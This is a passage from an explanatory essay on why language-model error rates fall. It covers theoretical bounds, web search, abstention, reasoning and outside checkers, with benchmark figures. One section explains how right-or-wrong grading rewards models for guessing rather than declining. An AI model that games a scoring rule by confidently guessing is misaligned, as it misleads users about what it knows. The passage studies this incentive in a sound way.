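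The remaining step is to estimate how many birthdays the model has had no chance to learn. Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. Take one birthday at random out of the training text. If 20% of the birthdays occur only once, there is a 20% chance that this person's birthday now appears nowhere in the text. A new question from the same source should therefore concern an unknown birthday about 20% of the time. Putting the steps together gives

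error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them with a birthday that occurs only once. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. With s = 20% and 100 million examples, it comes to about 18% minus δ. With only a million examples the third term grows to almost 12 percentage points, and the guaranteed error rate drops below 8%. The simple rule, by which 20% of birthdays occurring only once means at least 20% wrong answers, is thus an approximation for very large training sets. The bound also assumes that questions about each person are as frequent as mentions of that person in the training text.

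Kalai and colleagues also show that a well-calibrated model can get close to this minimum. More text can lower the minimum if it restates birthdays that had appeared only once, but training again on the same text can't, because repeating one person's obituary doesn't provide anyone else's birthday.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of this result, without questions or the option to decline. *Innovation* (2026) notes that, without an extra assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, the earlier version's margin of error grows with the amount of training text until the bound no longer rules anything out.

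*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in simulations, where the hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight in training to about 6% of the examples made the models less well calibrated and in some cases halved their hallucinations. Emphasising old data can therefore reduce errors by making a model less likely to produce unfamiliar statements, without adding facts or improving its maps.

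The bound applies only to base models that are well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else.

### What a map can and can't supply

Better structure can help a great deal with errors from unsuitable models, which Kalai and colleagues treat separately. Their example is an old type of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so if the sentences are equally common, the model will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however long it trains. A model that keeps track of who the sentence is about can get both right.

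Many facts lie between these extremes. If a university is in a city founded in 1850, a system with some grasp of history can narrow down the university's founding date by ruling out earlier centuries, but it still has to store the exact year.

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the distinction directly. Some facts in its set-up are arbitrary, such as that Alice's father is Bob and that Bob's mother is Carol. Others follow from a rule, such as that Carol is Alice's grandmother. A model has to store the facts about parents, but if it has learned the rule, it can use them to work out who the grandmother is.

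Their theory treats a model's memory as a budget that rules and arbitrary facts share, an approach that builds on *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026). Suppose a model must accept every true arbitrary fact, and that true facts are rare among all plausible claims. Then

share of false claims accepted ≥ e^(−R)

where R is the information the model keeps per arbitrary fact, measured with natural logarithms. To accept no more than 1% of the false claims, it needs at least 4.6 units per fact, or 6.6 bits. With half as much, it will accept at least 10%. Whatever part of a fixed budget goes to rules is no longer available for arbitrary facts.

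Xu and colleagues then trained small transformers on invented relations. They lowered the threshold for accepting a claim until each model accepted every true fact, then counted how many false arbitrary claims it also accepted. With the number of facts fixed, increasing the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 led models of a given size to accept more false claims. Larger models did better. Small and medium-sized models generally did best when neither arbitrary facts nor facts that follow from rules dominated the training data.

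A better map can therefore leave errors about arbitrary facts unchanged or increase them. It could also reduce them, if working out who the grandmothers are, rather than memorizing them, frees memory for more facts about parents. The theory does not establish which effect is larger in practice. The experiments measured which claims a model would accept. They did not measure what it would write in answer to a question or how much memory it devoted to rules.

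### Size, age and obscure facts

From experiments with invented facts, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that a model can store about 2 bits of factual information per weight. Other researchers later estimated about 3.6 bits. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, since there are 365 possibilities. At 2 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights could hold about 235 million birthdays if it stored nothing else, not even the names. Real models also need weights for grammar, reasoning and everything else, and a fact has to appear many times during training for a model to store it well.

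In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) looked for these limits in real language models. His test has 1,400 questions, ranging from well-known facts to the specialities of little-cited computer scientists. He removed questions whose answers a model could calculate or derive, and later excluded 89 ambiguous ones. Among 93 models with public weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a score about 16 percentage points higher.

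He then asked whether newer models do better than older ones of the same size. For 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy rose by 0.13 points per month, with a 95% range from −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no improvement. If accuracy had followed the trend on reasoning tests, it would have risen by about 1.3 points per month. This pattern would be expected if training methods have improved skills that follow from structure but not the storage of arbitrary facts. However, reasoning skills are not the same as world models, and the upper end of the range would still allow a gain of about four points per year.

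The link with size comes partly from the study's design. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions by difficulty and dropped questions that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one did not. His score also counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so it measures accuracy and gives little information about error rates. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.6, which Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals.

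Models can also fail to recall facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. Two of the questions were reversed, such as "Which band first played at this club?" instead of "Where did this band first play?" GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but, without extended reasoning, could not recall 25–33% of them.

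Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored after one success but as known only after four. The definitions less easily explain the difference between popular and rare facts. The leading models had stored nearly as many of the rare facts as of the popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 percentage points. Wikipedia is also a favourable source, since developers are likely to include it in their training data, whereas many of Li's questions concern people and places that few texts mention. On facts as well documented as those in Wikipedia, a newer model could make fewer errors just by getting better at retrieving what its weights already contain.

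## Web access and fewer errors

A system with web search can read a fact on a page and repeat it instead of recalling it from its weights. Its error rate may therefore fall even if its world model stays the same.

### Training on web text and searching the web

People call a chatbot "connected to the web" for two reasons. Developers train models on text collected from the web, which changes the weights and any map stored in them. Live search happens while the system is answering a question, and it adds text to the model's input without changing the weights.

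Suppose a street in the nine-junction town closes and the local newspaper reports it. If developers include the article in later training, the model's stored map may lose the street, and every later answer can reflect the closure. If the system finds the article by live search, it can use the news only while the article is in its input. The stored map still includes the street when the next user asks a question.

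Fact-checking articles can reduce errors in both ways. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that such articles may greatly improve a model's answers about false claims once they enter its training data, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The British charity Full Fact studied models already in use. From February 2026, its reporters asked several models about a claim just before publishing a fact-check, and asked again afterwards. Several models at first mistook a fake picture of a broken aircraft window for a real one, but all of them got it right the second time. The new page was probably the cause, because developers are unlikely to have retrained the models within days and the corrected answers in the trial often cited Full Fact's articles. However, two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image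 of Earth as real after the fact-check appeared. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers.

Even with fixed weights, a model computes new activations from the pages it receives. The experiments with invented graphs of fruits suggest that it can build a temporary map this way. A world model could therefore contribute to an answer based on search, but the language model might have just built it from the page.

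### From the question to the cited answer

*The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of tests that Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) developed at Google, includes a question about a drug listed as DB11978 in the DrugBank database. The system has to find the month of 2017 (October) in which the European Medicines Agency gave the drug "orphan" status, which is for treatments of rare diseases.

The system first decides whether to search, and if it doesn't, it can give a wrong answer based on outdated training data. Radiodays Europe reports that when testers from Radio France asked an assistant in May 2025 who the pope was, it named Francis, although Leo XIV had been pope for weeks. A model that represents which facts tend to change can use that information to decide when to search.

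Next, it writes a query. A search for "DB11978" and the agency's name may find nothing, because the agency's pages are more likely to use the drug's name. A system that has learned what DrugBank is can look up the name first and then search for the decision. In Google's test, models averaged between three and five searches per question.

The system selects pages from the search engine's results, and it may pick one that is unreliable or about a different drug. Knowledge of the subject helps here too, for instance in recognising the agency's own register as the best source. Models also differ in the sources they use. *HalluHard*, a 2026 test of long conversations, found that Claude cites encyclopedias more often than GPT models do, while GPT models more often retrieve research papers.

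A program then places text from the pages in the context, the input the model receives along with the question. If the program cuts a long page short, the line with the date may be missing, and the model can't work out the date from its knowledge of medicine.

When the model then writes its answer, it could mistake the month of the application for the month of the decision. This mistake is less likely if the model has learned how the agency works. One of Google's tests isolates this step by supplying a document and asking for a long answer based only on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.0%, although it did much better at recalling facts and at searching.

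Finally, the system cites its sources, and a citation can be wrong even if the answer is right. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the pages cited in the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results did not support about one in nine claims. The journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy asked seven chatbots for the day's news from Quebec every day for a month. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, only 311 of the 839 links they gave him led to an actual article, and only 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary.

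Longer research tasks give a system more chances to make such mistakes. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) counts a task as containing a hallucination if the system cites an invalid source or gives an answer that its source does not support. The best system tested, OpenAI's Deep Research, hallucinated in 23% of tasks, and every other system did so in at least half.

### Fewer errors with the same weights

Suppose that a model gets 40% of a set of questions wrong when it answers closed-book. With web access, it finds a good page for 80% of the questions and misreads 5% of those pages. It answers the remaining 20% from memory. Then

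error rate = 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 8% + 4% = 12%

The error rate has fallen by 28 percentage points. The weights have not changed, so a better stored map cannot explain this fall.

The example assumes the questions without a good page are no harder than the others. But facts that are hard to find online are probably also rare in the training text. If the model gets 70% of those questions wrong from memory, the overall error rate is 18%. If it instead finds a false page for each of them and answers from it, the rate is 24%.

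A better stored map also makes less difference once the system can search. If it cut the closed-book error rate from 40% to 20%, the error rate with search would fall only from 12% to 8%. The map could also improve the search itself. If the system found good pages for 90% of the questions instead of 80%, with no change in what it could recall, the error rate with search would fall from 12% to 8.5%.

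### The same model with search on and off

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes GPT-5 Thinking as the successor to the reasoning model o3. OpenAI tested both models, with and without web access, on LongFact prompts for long answers about concepts or about objects such as people and places, and on FActScore prompts for biographies. The table shows the percentage of claims that were false.

| Test | o3, search off | o3, search on | GPT-5 Thinking, search off | GPT-5 Thinking, search on |
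|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

In OpenAI's tests on the biographies, turning on search reduced o3's error rate by 18.5 points, and replacing o3 with GPT-5 Thinking without search reduced it by 20.5 points. These effects overlap, because making both changes reduced the rate by only 23.2 points, from 24.2% to 1.0%. Adding search after the new model reduces the rate by a further 2.7 points, while adding the new model after search reduces it by a further 4.7, so there is no single correct figure for how much of the fall is due to search. On both parts of LongFact, the new model contributed more than search, whichever change came first.

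So errors fell from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking even without search, as the world-model explanation requires. However, GPT-5 compares less well with the older GPT-4o. A *Nature* article, partly reproduced in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, gives GPT-4o an error rate of 1.1% on the LongFact questions about objects without search, slightly lower than GPT-5's 1.4%. On this test, o3 had made more errors than GPT-4o, and GPT-5 mostly reversed that increase.

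OpenAI also left search on for both models when it compared GPT-4o with the standard version of GPT-5 on prompts from ChatGPT users. The fall in the share of incorrect claims, from 12.9% to 9.6%, therefore can't come from adding web access, though GPT-5 may have searched more often or more skilfully. GPT-5 also made fewer correct claims per response (5.9, compared with 6.8 for GPT-4o, in OpenAI's chart), so part of the improvement may come from saying less.

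Search makes the most difference where a model would otherwise have to recall arbitrary details. According to the *Nature* article, GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of citations of academic papers wrong. Even a good world model of a research field would not contain the exact title and year of every paper. In *HalluHard* (2026), search reduced the error rate of a newer model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, from 28.1% to 6.4% on one measure and from 73.8% to 51.6% on another. The second result shows that many errors can remain even with search.

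### Google's separate scores for memory and search

The FACTS tests measure a model's stored knowledge and its use of search separately. For the closed-book test, Cheng and colleagues collected 2,104 questions that users care about and whose answers are in Wikipedia. They kept only questions that five models with public weights all failed to answer. The search test has 1,884 questions, many of which require combining facts from several pages. One asks which of the films written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. All models used the same search engine, so differences in their scores can't come from the quality of its results for a given query.

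In the table, "wrong" is whatever remains after right and declined answers, so it includes a few answers that the grader could not classify.

| Model | Closed-book: right / wrong / declined | With search: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% / 22% / 1% | 84% / 12% / 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% / 35% / 2% | 64% / 24% / 13% |
| GPT-5 | 56% / 31% / 13% | 78% / 13% / 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% / 56% / 14% | 73% / 10% / 17% |
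| GPT-5 mini | 16% / 16% / 68% | 68% / 10% / 23% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had similar error rates with search, although one got more than half of the closed-book questions wrong and the other declined to answer most of them. A model that stores few of the facts needed for the closed-book test can evidently still find most of the answers in the test with search.

The two columns are based on different questions, so comparing them does not measure the effect of turning search on. Gemini 2.5 Pro's similar scores don't mean that search didn't help it. The search test leaves out every question that the related Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without search, and two of the test's four parts also leave out questions that Gemini models could answer with search. This probably put Gemini models at a disadvantage.

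Cheng's team reports one comparison of results with and without search on similar questions. While building the test, they replaced a name in each simple question with a description, so "John Lennon" might become "Yoko Ono's spouse". The Gemini models of the time answered 30% of these questions correctly without search and only 38% with it. A search engine finds pages, but the system still has to work out what to search for and how to combine the results.

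### False claims in the news

Search can also lead a system to repeat false claims. In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI researchers trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to use a text-based browser. With a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, GPT-3 responded "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions in TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. WebGPT almost always tried to answer and repeated fewer misconceptions than GPT-3, but it sometimes quoted unreliable sources.

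NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found a similar trade-off in commercial chatbots. It regularly audits them by asking about false claims that are spreading online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the audits of August 2024 and August 2025. The table adds the July 2025 audit, from its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
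|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard attributes the rise to live search, because chatbots that used to decline to answer now draw on a web that propagandists have filled with false stories. In one test, it asked ten chatbots whether the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu had compared his compatriots to a flock of sheep. He had not, but The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that six of them said he had. The false story came from a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites.

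The chatbots also gave more right answers than a year earlier. According to a NewsGuard press release (2025), the share of responses that failed to debunk the claim, including refusals, fell from 49% to 35%. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses p points, the chatbots did better in August 2025 than in August 2024 for any p below about 0.82. But when they did answer, they were wrong 35% of the time, compared with 26% (18/69) in August 2024.

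The audit can't show that search caused the change. Between the two dates, developers also replaced the models and made them decline less often, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard also chooses new claims for each audit. The rate of false answers rose by 15 points between July and August 2025 alone, almost as much as over the whole year, probably more because of the choice of claims than because of the chatbots. NewsGuard's June report (2025) attributes that month's failures to fast-moving events, in which false claims spread before reliable reports were available.

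Results from 2026 are somewhat better. In January, 11 chatbots repeated false claims in just over 28% of their responses, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In July, NewsGuard and NPR put 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots with web access. Half of the questions were neutral, and half assumed the false story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. They did better than ordinary search engines, which NPR counted as failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. But in September, Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots were still serving content from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

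### The EBU and BBC study

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to ordinary questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was poor sourcing, in 31% of answers, so the 45% figure is not an error rate in the sense used here. Significant inaccuracies occurred in 20%.

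In one response, Gemini relied on a satirical radio programme when asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and linked to a newspaper's video that contained none of the information. The assistants did worst on fast-changing stories. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of the responses about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

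The study did not test the assistants with search switched off, so it can't show whether search made them better or worse. The journalists also told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Most users don't do this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The BBC's own results suggest progress over a few months. The share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37%, although the assistants also declined fewer questions.

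A Polish repetition of the study produced similar results (Markowska, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości*, 2026). The EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

### Does searching well take a world model?

Defenders of the world-model explanation can reply that a web page is of little use to a system that can't judge it or connect it with anything else. Suppose the system reads online that the street between E and F has closed. The page doesn't list new routes, so the system needs a map of the town to find one. In that case, it needs both search and the map to avoid errors.

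The map is less useful for deciding which pages to trust. If a second page wrongly says that a diagonal street connects A and E, both pages conflict with the stored map, but only the second is false. A system that trusted its map over every page would reject both. To tell them apart, a system needs to represent facts about the sources, such as who is in a position to know and who has a reason to lie. The story about Grosu raises the same problem, since no model of Moldovan politics contains everything a politician has said.

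Some chatbots appear to judge sources. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Other evidence suggests that the supply of pages matters a great deal. In the same test, Claude's answers included state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Wack found more generally that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The search engine can also help. The *WebGPT* paper partly attributes its system's preference for reliable sources to Bing's filtering.

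The FACTS results are a rough test of whether models that know more also search better. Across the 15 models, the correlation between the closed-book score and the search score is about 0.5 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Without Gemini 3 Pro, which came first on both, it is only about 0.3. GPT-5 mini answered slightly more of the search questions than Gemini 2.5 Pro but only a quarter as many of the closed-book ones, so a model evidently doesn't need to recall many facts to search well. But the closed-book test measures recall of single facts, and a small model could store few of them and still understand well how drug agencies or film careers work.

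The improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro gives the reply more support. Gemini 3 Pro used the same search engine and made slightly fewer searches per question, yet accuracy rose from 64% to 84%. Access to search can't explain this, since both models had it. Gemini 3 Pro must have made better use of the results or relied more on what it already knew. Better domain models could account for that, but so could more training in using search tools.

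Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by damaging the domain model and giving the system the same pages before and after. If the domain model matters for using search, the error rate should rise on questions that require combining the pages with knowledge of that subject, but change little on questions whose answers are stated on a page.

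## Other causes of falling error rates: abstention, reasoning and checking

A chatbot can make fewer errors without search or a better model of its subject. It may decline questions it would have got wrong, write out intermediate steps before it answers, or use a program to check its work.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability q of being right, its expected score for guessing is q, which is above 0. Even guessing a stranger's birthday, with q = 1/365, scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues conclude that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score "I don't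 know" below a fair answer that contains made-up details.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score for guessing is

q − (1 − q) × k

which is above 0 only if q is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, as on AA-Omniscience, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With 3 points the threshold is 75%, and with 9 points it is 90%.

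Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to include the confidence threshold. If the penalty for wrong answers is unstated, whether a cautious or a bold model scores best depends on the penalty used. A model that adjusts to a stated threshold could score best under any penalty. They propose adding thresholds to the leading tests, such as SWE-bench, which grades software repairs, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while the main tests reward guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing.

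Their lower bound on errors applies to base models, while this argument is meant to explain why errors survive post-training. It shows which behaviour scores best but does not prove that training produces it, and some recent models abstain often despite the incentive to guess. It does suggest that error rates depend partly on how developers reward uncertainty, which they can change without giving the model new information about the world.

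### Half the questions declined

In an article accompanying their preprint, Kalai and colleagues published OpenAI's figures for two of its small models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. The figures show how much abstention can affect error rates.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |

The newer model's error rate is 49 percentage points lower, but it also gave slightly fewer right answers, so on balance the drop did not come from turning wrong answers into right ones. The newer model would score higher under any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer.

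Declining more often explains only part of the difference. If o4-mini had declined questions at random until it also reached 52%, it would have got about 12% right and 36% wrong, so random abstention would account for 39 of the 49 points. To get 22% right and 26% wrong, GPT-5-thinking-mini must have been better at choosing which questions to decline, able to answer more of them, or both. OpenAI's figures don't show which, because they don't include a run in which the model had to answer every question.

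Deciding which questions to decline can be easier than answering them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can simply decline a question in that language. A model that has learned some Māori has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be right.

### Familiar names and invented answers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations that determine whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, declines to answer. To make these computations easier to interpret, they trained a second network to approximate the model's computations using 30 million features, patterns of activation that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then tested their findings by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

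When the model continues text, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asks the chatbot which sport Batkin plays, it apologises and says it has no definitive record of him. The researchers trace the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default refusal. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress the refusal, so the model answers.

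Interventions mostly confirmed this account. When Lindsey's team strengthened the familiar-name features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the corresponding features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave responses such as "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism can also lead to false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but that the model could not reliably name one of his papers and so produced a plausible title. When they suppressed these features strongly enough, the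 model declined to answer. It declined without intervention when the question was about Josh Batson, one of the researchers.

The account is incomplete. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an effect. The team gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

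### Is this a model of the system's own knowledge?

Which questions a system can answer is a fact about the world, so a structure that tracked this could in principle be a world model. Lindsey and colleagues describe these circuits as a primitive form of "metacognition", which usually means thinking about one's own thinking. The interventions show that the system uses the features, which is one condition for a world model.

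But they match their domain only roughly, because they respond to whether a name is familiar, and a system may have stored a person's profession but nothing the person wrote. In this they resemble the metal strip in a thermostat. A fuller model of the system's knowledge would represent that it can name Karpathy's field but not his papers. This evidence suggests that "answer if the name is familiar" is a heuristic.

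A model's activations may also contain a finer signal of whether it will answer a particular question correctly. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a trivia question, before it began its answer. When they compared a question that a seven-billion-weight version of Mistral would answer correctly with one it would get wrong, the probe gave the first a higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't show that the model uses the signal to decide when to decline.

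Even a detailed model of this kind would cover only the system itself and contain nothing about geography or medicine. In closed-book answering, improving it could reduce wrong answers by making the system decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, but it would not supply the right answers.

### When the first answer arrives too late

A model can answer more questions correctly if it writes out its reasoning, with no change to its weights. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied how six language models handle such questions when they have to answer immediately.

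To find out where each name first appears, they copied activations into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what they represent. When a 40-layer version of Llama 2 answered correctly, Lennon typically appeared around layer 8, at the position of the song title, and Ono around layer 17, at the end of the question.

The order matters because information passes through the layers only once for each token the model produces. If Lennon appears only after the layers that can retrieve his spouse, the model can't use those layers. It may then fail the combined question even though it answers both parts correctly when asked separately. In the smaller of the two Llama 3 models studied, intermediate answers such as Lennon first appeared around layer 12 in these failures, compared with layer 9 when the model succeeded.

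Biran's team tested this explanation by copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the model continue from there. This corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position they changed. They tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted it as corrected if any pair worked, so using the same pair for every question would correct fewer.

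Writing out the steps has a similar effect. Once the model has written that the performer is John Lennon, his name is part of the input and passes through all the layers. Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better than copying activations. A larger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* (Communications of the ACM), Mor Geva, one of the researchers, says that bigger models tend to use the first half of their layers to find a single fact, however many layers they have.

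Models sometimes complete both steps internally. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey's team replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model therefore used the intermediate step, although the researchers found that it also used a shortcut from the question to the answer.

More recent work supports the idea that timing matters. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds a transition between the two steps at layer 5 of the model it examines. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested three models with seven or eight billion weights. When they didn't write out their reasoning, they correctly combined facts from their original training only 51–55% of the time. Shi then taught them new facts, for example that a person had become a citizen of Japan.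 The models could repeat these facts almost perfectly, but they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that relied on them, such as who the head of state of the person's new country was.

Shi found that the model's activations still represented the old country at the point where the second step needed the new one. Inserting the activations for the new country at a middle layer corrected many answers, but inserting them at a late layer in similar tests did not. Shi also changed the training so that a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name produced activations close to those for the new country. Accuracy then rose to 62–71%.

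A defender of the world-model explanation could reasonably call Shi's change an improvement in the world model, because a new fact now affected the answers that depend on it. Written reasoning, by contrast, avoids errors without repairing the gap in the world model that causes them. If newer systems make fewer errors on such questions because they write out their steps, their world models may be no more coherent than before.

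DeepSeek-V3 got letter counting wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts letters reliably because it first spells the word out and then counts the letters one by one.

### Why reasoning also helps with one-step questions

Reasoning helps even with questions that require only one fact, which should not need intermediate steps. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with reasoning switched on and off. About 90% of the questions in one of its two tests, SimpleQA Verified, required a single step. Reasoning improved results on both tests, and the researchers found no evidence that it helped more with complex questions than with simple ones.

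Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. Gekhman's team replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the repeated sentence on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set of questions. The meaningless text gave the model more tokens over which to compute. On SimpleQA Verified, adding more of it improved results up to about 2,000 tokens and then made them worse.

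The content of the reasoning also matters. The researchers extracted the facts the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and added the rest to the question. With reasoning switched off, adding these facts still provided most of the benefit of reasoning. A related fact apparently makes the right answer easier to retrieve, much as a person may remember an actor's name after recalling some of the actor's films. However, reasoning that contained invented facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

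Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning mostly helps with facts a model has already stored. Among facts that reasoning models could not recall directly, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored ones but at most 20% of the others. It was especially useful for reversed questions, such as which band first played at a certain club. When the question was reversed, GPT-5 recalled about 9 percentage points fewer of its stored facts without reasoning, but only 2 points fewer with it.

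Longer reasoning doesn't reduce every kind of error. In HalluWorld, some models made more errors about causes and consequences when they reasoned at length.

### Calculators, code and second passes

A system can also hand part of a task to another program. For arithmetic, the model writes an expression such as 387 × 46, a calculator evaluates it, and the result becomes part of the model's input. For longer procedures, the model writes a short program, another program runs it, and the model receives the output or an error message, which it can use to correct the code.

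These tools remove only some reasoning errors. Suppose a cyclist rides 60 km at 30 km/h and another 60 km at 60 km/h. If the model calculates the average speed as (30 + 60)/2, the calculator will correctly return 45 km/h, but the ride takes three hours, so the average is actually 40 km/h. The calculator can do the arithmetic for the model, but the model still has to represent the situation, including how distance, time and speed are related, to write the right expression.

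In a second pass, the same model or another one reads a draft answer and looks for mistakes. How much this helps depends on how well the checker separates right answers from wrong ones. Let e be the share of first answers that are wrong, m the share of wrong answers the checker misses, and a the share of right answers it accepts. If the system keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, and the attempts are independent, then

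error rate = e × m / [e × m + (1 − e) × a]

Checking can lower a model's error rate without improving its first answers. If 20% of those answers are wrong, a strict checking program that misses 10% of the wrong ones and accepts every right one lowers the error rate among accepted answers to about 2% (0.02/0.82). If the check is instead a second pass that misses half of the wrong answers and accepts 90% of the right ones, the rate falls only to about 12% (0.10/0.82).

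Assuming that attempts are independent often overstates the benefit of repeating them. When Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, some questions got the same wrong answer at least half the time. Trying again is unlikely to help with these, and taking the most common answer would select the mistake. A model checking its own answer may also miss an error because its information is still wrong or incomplete.

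The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues in the *Communications of the ACM* article that language models can't guarantee correct results and should work with outside checkers. Google's AlphaProof, for example, writes mathematical proofs in a formal language called Lean. A program rejects any proof with an invalid step, and AlphaProof tries again until one passes. The checker contains the exact rules for valid proofs, so the combined system has a reliable model of them even if the language model doesn't. But such checkers have to be adapted to each application, and they can't verify most statements about history or the news. The article considers this design a poor fit for general chatbots.

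### Right activations, wrong answers

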